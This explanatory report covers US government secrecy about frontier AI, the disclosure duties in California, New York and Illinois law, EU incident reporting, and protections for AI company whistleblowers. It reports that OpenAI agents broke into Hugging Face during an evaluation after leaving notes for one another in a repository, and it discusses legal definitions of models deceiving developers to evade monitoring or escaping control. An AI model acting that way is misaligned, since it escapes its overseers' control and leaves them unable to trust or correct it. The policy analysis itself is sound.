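# Government Secrecy, Disclosure Laws and Whistleblowers in Frontier AI

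## What would national secrecy about AI hide, and from whom?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defines it as a general-purpose model that takes more computing to train than any before it and that may pose significant risks to national security. The paper puts the current threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure California law uses. Training on that scale takes so much money and so many specialised chips that governments need to watch only five to ten companies in the world. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

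Frontier AI companies know a great deal about their models that outsiders cannot see. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to disclose some of this information by publishing safety documents and reporting serious incidents. California also protects employees who raise concerns. But federal officials treat the same models as a national asset in a contest with China, and a government that wants to keep its lead may want less disclosed.

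### What a developer knows

National secrecy about AI could hide seven kinds of information: model weights, training methods, capability test results, safety test results, incident records, security weaknesses, and the existence of unreleased models. These differ greatly in how much a rival would gain from them and how much an overseer needs them.

Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Getting them right costs billions of dollars. As the Greek news outlet ProtoThema explains in *No one is safe* (2026), a thief who copied them would gain much of the capability without that expense, and could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Training methods include the choice of data, the algorithms and many small engineering discoveries. A rival can learn these without stealing a file, because an engineer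 can remember them and pass them on. Hardly anyone argues that the public should have the weights or the training methods. An outside evaluator may need to run a model and examine the systems around it, but doesn't need a copy of the weights.

Capability test results describe what a model can do, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Safety test results describe whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether a determined user can get round the refusal. Here rivals and overseers start to want the same information. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to improve their own systems. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor convened, says developers can publish general information about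 risks without undermining security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks. Developers can also share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk, provided the government keeps it safe.

Incident records describe what went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI researchers traced the break-in back to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. An overseer can learn from such a record where the developer's controls failed and how long nobody noticed. The record may also contain working techniques for a break-in.

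Some security weaknesses are in the developer's own defences, and its models find others in everyone else's. Publishing either kind before it is fixed helps attackers.

The seventh kind is the mere existence of an unreleased model. Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, and Nolan notes that many proposals for governing AI have overlooked this internal use. An unreleased model played a part in the Hugging Face break-in, so overseers need at least to know that such models exist. The same knowledge would help a rival, because anyone who hears that a competitor has reached some capability knows that the search is worth the money.

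### The five audiences

Information about a model can go to the public, a state regulator, a federal agency, cleared officials and congressional committees, or foreign governments.

The public includes customers, journalists, academic researchers and smaller AI companies. It also includes every foreign intelligence service, since nobody can publish a document to Americans alone, and this causes most of the difficulty. A state regulator can receive a report in confidence, although its staff do not ordinarily hold federal security clearances. A federal agency can also test the model itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

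Cleared officials and congressional committees can learn what the government has classified (formally marked as secret and restricted to people with a clearance and a need to know), but they must be careful about what they repeat. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The tool was Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company offers only to selected users because of its skill at finding security flaws. The NSA declined to comment. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) then reported, citing an anonymous official, that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an agreed test, but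 that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The public had no way to tell which account was right.

Information that the United States keeps secret from China is also secret from allies such as the United Kingdom, unless someone decides to share it with them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, argues that allied defenders will need the same capabilities that justify restriction.

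### One discovery, told to some

In late 2026 these audiences learned very different amounts about a discovery in encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

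The public had heard a little three days earlier, on 2 December. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, and added that the threat was not immediate or widespread. The NSA also told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. In its guidance, the agency told them to find and remove several common encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods.

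Federal officials therefore knew what the companies had reported, network operators had instructions, and everyone else had a warning without the reasons for it. Foreign intelligence services learned what the public learned, including that there was something worth looking for. Neither Matishak and Martin nor *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) mentions a state regulator among those the companies informed.

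Partial disclosure also caused problems. Caputo and colleagues describe a week in which bitcoin plunged, shares in cybersecurity firms soared, and even specialists struggled to judge how serious the threat was. By that Saturday, a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

Anthropic was more open about what was evidently a different finding from the same period. One of its models had produced a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer, quantum-resistant encryption. The company showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government, then published it. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Outsiders could check this work themselves, but they had to take the other finding on trust.

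### From trade secrecy to a government project

Secrecy about AI can tighten by degrees. The usual steps, from the loosest to the strictest, are these:

1. Trade secrecy. A company keeps its methods and models to itself for commercial reasons, through confidentiality agreements and limits on who can see what.
2. Security hardening. The company, perhaps with government help, builds defences strong enough to stop foreign spies as well as ordinary criminals.
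3. Controlled information. The government restricts who may receive information or technology that remains unclassified, for instance by barring exports or access by foreign nationals.
4. Classification. The government marks information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and people without clearance may no longer see it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points to the Atomic Energy Act, the statute that governs nuclear secrets, as a precedent for classifying AI research.
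5. A government-run project. The state takes charge of frontier development itself. It could get there without nationalising any company: as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes, a project that monopolised the necessary computing resources would amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else.

American companies began keeping secrets about AI long ago, and their contracts can also bind outsiders. Anthropic gave partners access to an early version of Mythos under confidentiality terms that the company says the partners requested. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that the company later loosened those terms so that findings could be shared more widely.

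The research organisation RAND rates the security of AI developers on a five-level scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the assessments, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level three. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remains exposed to the most capable states. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, it weakens one argument for secrecy, because withholding a safety document from Americans does little to hold back a rival who can steal the model itself. Stronger defences, such as the stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data that ProtoThema lists, could also slow the companies' work.

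The federal government took the third step in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all of its customers, which shut out Americans as well, at least for a time. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

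President Trump took a fourth, partial step in Executive Order 14409, which the White House published on 2 June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models qualify, and the order creates no compulsory licence. On its public terms, the order makes the government's own measurement process secret, but not everything a developer knows.

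Officials also wrote a second document under the order, a voluntary framework that lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. They neither classified nor published it. An official told Axios that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while allied governments were still waiting to see the rules. According to Nolan, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on employee access. This matters for whistleblowers because some of the developer's own staff might no longer be able to see the model.

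Nobody had taken the fifth step by early December 2026. Its advocates included Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and its opponents included Adam Thierer, who argued against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

While the US government kept these rules from the public, it was asking AI companies for more information. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating body that Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, instructed AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Leading developers had also signed a White House accord in September. By December they were promising to hire outside auditors before the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee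 by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*). The government may therefore end up better informed about frontier AI than ever, through channels that outsiders cannot inspect.

People disagree about whether that is good enough. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in civilian hands, told Nolan's readers that oversight belongs where people can see and question it. Semafor compared AI with medicines and cars, which no one approves by secret methods, but granted that a government would want to keep knowledge of offensive hacking abilities private in any case. Both positions leave open whether hiding information from a rival also means hiding it from the people who are supposed to hold developers to account.

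## What must frontier AI developers disclose by law, and to whom?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose some information about their models to the public and other information to a state agency. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York and Illinois legislatures borrowed much of their text from California's law, so the three laws share most definitions and many duties.

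Developers publish part of the required information on their own websites and send the rest to a state agency in confidence.

### Which companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so some duties can apply before the model is finished. The total includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind, for example, has to count the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

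New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies, so it could cover a foreign developer.

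None of the three statutes names a company. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York, and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives OpenAI, Google and Meta as examples of companies with models above the computing threshold. These are press descriptions, and each company, including xAI, has to work out for itself whether it is covered. New York's regulator must publish a list of the large developers that register, which should be the first official record of which companies are covered there.

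The group may change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer in California must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects:

1. how the developer uses national, international and industry standards
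2. what thresholds it uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities
3. what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold
4. how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. when it updates the framework
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering
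8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. how it makes sure that its staff carry all this out
10. how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the controls meant to oversee it

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own safety thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules. A company that promises less therefore risks fewer penalties, but the public can read what it promised.

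The framework deals only with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

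The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces lawfully use a model in a dangerous operation, the developer therefore has no duty to address the risk from that operation in its published framework.

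The second public document is the transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This basic information would not help a rival much. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many AI companies already publish with a new model.

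The statute requires only summaries of the assessments, so a developer can describe the result of a hacking test without publishing the test or the methods used. Readers must therefore rely on the company's own account. To limit this problem, the California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

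A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to someone whose main purpose is to evaluate it does not count. A developer can use a new model inside the company for months without publishing a report. It can also give the model to a federal agency for testing, as the voluntary federal framework provides, without having to publish one. Supplying the model to an agency for ordinary use would require a report, unless another exception applied.

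### What developers must report to California in confidence

California covers part of the gap before release through confidential reports. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The office receives summaries only of assessments a developer has made, so the usefulness of the reports depends partly on which assessments the developer commits to in its framework.

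The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the office's portal accepts the summaries, as well as reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of these four descriptions:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
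2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The first three kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident. People who want more secrecy about AI fear this kind of theft most, and California's reporting duty mostly does not cover it. The chapter of SB 53 that protects employees uses a wider definition, which also includes theft of weights that leads to property damage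 or loss.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. The developer has some room to judge whether the model deceived it or merely failed, and whether the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for testing covers only evaluations meant to elicit the deception, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as its coding ability, could still cause a reportable incident.

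A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The developer can amend its report if it learns more.

The report can be short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. These items do not include weights, training methods or the technical details of an attack, so the regulator may need to ask further questions to understand why the incident happened.

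Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, and failing to follow its own framework. For the smallest company subject to this penalty, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

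### New York: a shorter deadline and a dedicated regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one close to California's law. Large developers must publish the same kind of framework as in California, though New York requires them to describe their practices "in detail". The transparency report and the definition of a critical safety incident are the same in substance in both states.

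New York's incident reporting rule differs from California's mainly in timing. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but legislative leaders secured 72 hours instead, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying the report by continuing to investigate. It also means New York may receive early reports that turn out to be mistaken, or that describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

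These reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers describe the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. New York has given DIGIT broad power to write rules, so it can consider requiring more reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident, without waiting for a new statute. California's disaster agency lacks such broad power. The rulemaking power in SB 53's reporting provisions extends only to deciding which federal rules can stand in for the state's.

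New York also requires large developers to register. According to Infobae, the portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. A large developer cannot lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must also help pay for the regulator. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three points of contact and its major owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

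In New York, large developers must send DIGIT summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas developers in California can set their own schedule. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The National Law Review reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

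A new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to open their systems to an auditor, and it has no whistleblower provisions.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027 and renew their registration every year. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028.

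According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

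The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's publication and safety-framework requirements, so a finding that a company kept its promises does not establish that its models are safe. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

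The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or making copies. California and New York require developers to keep unredacted originals, but neither state requires a routine outside check of what the company removed.

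| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Same | Same; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
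| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
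| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Gives way to federal contracts | Yes, where they strictly conflict | No such clause | No such clause |

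### How the laws protect sensitive information

All three legislatures expected some of this information to be sensitive and wrote in several protections, including redaction. A developer may remove passages from the documents it publishes where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law.

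The developer decides what to redact without first asking a state or federal official. In the published version it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company that removes a passage about a model's ability to attack power grids might write that it cut cyber test results on national security grounds. It could write less if even that sentence revealed too much. Keeping the unredacted information preserves evidence in case anyone later challenges a redaction, but outsiders will find it hard to know which redactions to challenge.

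SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact the documents they publish, but neither gives them a similar right for the confidential reports they send to the state. As the two laws are worded, a company cannot omit information from an incident report merely because it thinks the information is sensitive for national security. Federal law could still forbid the company to tell state officials, for example because the information is classified, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

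Public-records laws normally let citizens request documents that a government agency holds. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from such requests. The California Legislature justified its exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers, if the state obtains them.

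As a result, none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the public that a critical safety incident has happened. The agencies must publish yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. The reports must leave out anything that would compromise national security, trade secrets, public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency may also have to keep its descriptions vague so that readers can't identify the company.

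California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has the same rule. In New York, DIGIT can send reports to other governmental bodies and may, but need not, weigh those risks. The reports remain exempt from public-records requests after DIGIT passes them on. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. If states shared reports this way, a federal official who wanted to keep an incident secret would have to persuade more people to stay quiet.

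California and New York law also allow federal incident reporting to replace state reporting. Each state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard meets its state reporting duty by complying with that standard, and breaks state law if it fails to comply. The federal Super Intelligence Force has already told AI companies to report incidents, but a developer can rely on that instruction in place of state reporting only if the state has designated it.

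The states differ on what they would still learn under such an arrangement. A New York developer must send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it files the original. California does not require copies, and the federal rule need not provide for reports to the state, so California could approve a federal system and stop receiving incident reports from the companies that chose it. Illinois does not require copies either, but it will accept a federal standard only if the standard includes comparable independent audits.

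Where California's SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, the contract prevails. For example, a defence agency might buy a model specially modified for its own use, under a contract that forbids the company to reveal the model's purpose. Supplying the model would normally count as deployment, so the company would have to publish a transparency report that included the model's intended uses. The contract would override that duty to the extent that the two conflicted, but the company's other obligations would remain.

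The statute does not define "strictly". The natural reading is that a company must be unable to obey both the contract and the act, so a contract that only discouraged disclosure would not be enough. Even so, federal agencies could use the clause to limit disclosure without a new act of Congress or a court ruling. The clause does not require the company to tell California that it is relying on it, so state officials might not know what information they had not received. The New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent clause.

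### The European Union's duty to report

American developers that offer their models in Europe must also comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which is presumed of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the Act can cover events far smaller than the catastrophes in the American laws. The Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a commercial system is not exempt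 just because an army also uses it. A developer could therefore have to tell European officials about an incident that the American government would prefer to keep secret.

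## What can employees of AI companies reveal, and what protects them?

Often only a developer's own staff can tell whether its safety documents, redactions and incident reports are honest. They may hesitate to speak because they have signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs or shares. American law only partly protects whistleblowers at AI companies, meaning current or former workers who report wrongdoing or danger inside the company.

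### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Vox reported in May 2024 that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

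OpenAI's non-disparagement clause went further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which requires former employees to keep secrets such as training methods. The clause also covered opinions, so Kokotajlo could have broken it by telling a journalist that he thought OpenAI was careless, even if he revealed nothing new.

After Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI then released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Sayidali and colleagues attribute this retreat to press coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The clause could also discourage criticism without OpenAI ever enforcing it, since people who signed to keep their equity never found out whether the company would have taken it.

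The dispute then reached federal officials. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, reports that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that the company was using restrictive non-disclosure agreements to silence people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, also wrote to Altman about the agreements in 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

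### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

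The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity or other benefits an employee has already earned.
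2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

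The signatories therefore accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until a company had such a process, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

The third and fourth principles conflict when the danger is a trade secret. For example, an employee who believes that a new training method makes models deceive their testers can't explain the problem to outsiders without describing the method. Under the letter's principles, she would first take the concern to the board, a regulator or the independent organisation, and go public only if they failed to act. The letter doesn't specify who would decide that they had failed.

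OpenAI replied that it agreed on the importance of rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law did not help

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. The dangers the signatories feared came mostly from conduct that was still legal. In 2024 no American statute required a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, so an employee who thought the tests were inadequate had no violation to report.

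The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal employees, and protects them when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Other federal laws protect private-sector workers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI employees can sometimes use the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, if their company breaks securities laws when it markets its technology or seeks investors. An employee could therefore have stronger protection for reporting that a company exaggerated what its model can do than for reporting that the model is dangerous.

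California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. It doesn't protect reports of dangerous but legal conduct, and it doesn't cover contractors.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee from dismissal for warning a government body beforehand that the model under test could escape its test environment.

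### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 narrowed the gap in two ways. First, it created new legal duties, and so new violations that employees can report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that California's general law protects employees who report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken SB 53, for example by publishing a misleading safety claim, failing to report an incident or ignoring its own framework. Before SB 53, a broken safety promise was not in itself a violation that an employee could report under the general law.

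SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe, but need not prove, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

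The statute doesn't list the jobs that qualify. LawAI notes that a court could include anyone who works on information security, because the definition of a critical safety incident in this part of SB 53 includes some thefts of model weights. A court could instead include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees may have to decide whether to speak up before a court settles the question.

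The danger must also meet the statute's high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, and that an employee can hardly calculate such numbers for a new technology. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months might not qualify. New York's general labour law, by contrast, can protect an employee who warns about harm to one person.

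SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity limits which employee warnings are protected, as well as what published documents cover. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government work can still be deadly, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. Employees of a frontier developer who feared a lawful military use of their model could not rely on the law's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk.

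SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes a warning to any of these recipients:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The statute does not define "federal authority", and both LawAI and Luskin doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. Employees who report violations of law to that office are still protected, because the general law covers reports to any government agency.

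Journalists and the public are not on the list either. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The Right to Warn letter called for employees to have this option when other channels fail.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint.

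LawAI finds two weaknesses in the anonymous reporting channel. An employee may use it in good faith, but if the company retaliates, the employee has a claim under SB 53 only by meeting the stricter test of reasonable cause. SB 53 also doesn't expressly forbid a company from working out who sent an anonymous report, which might be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

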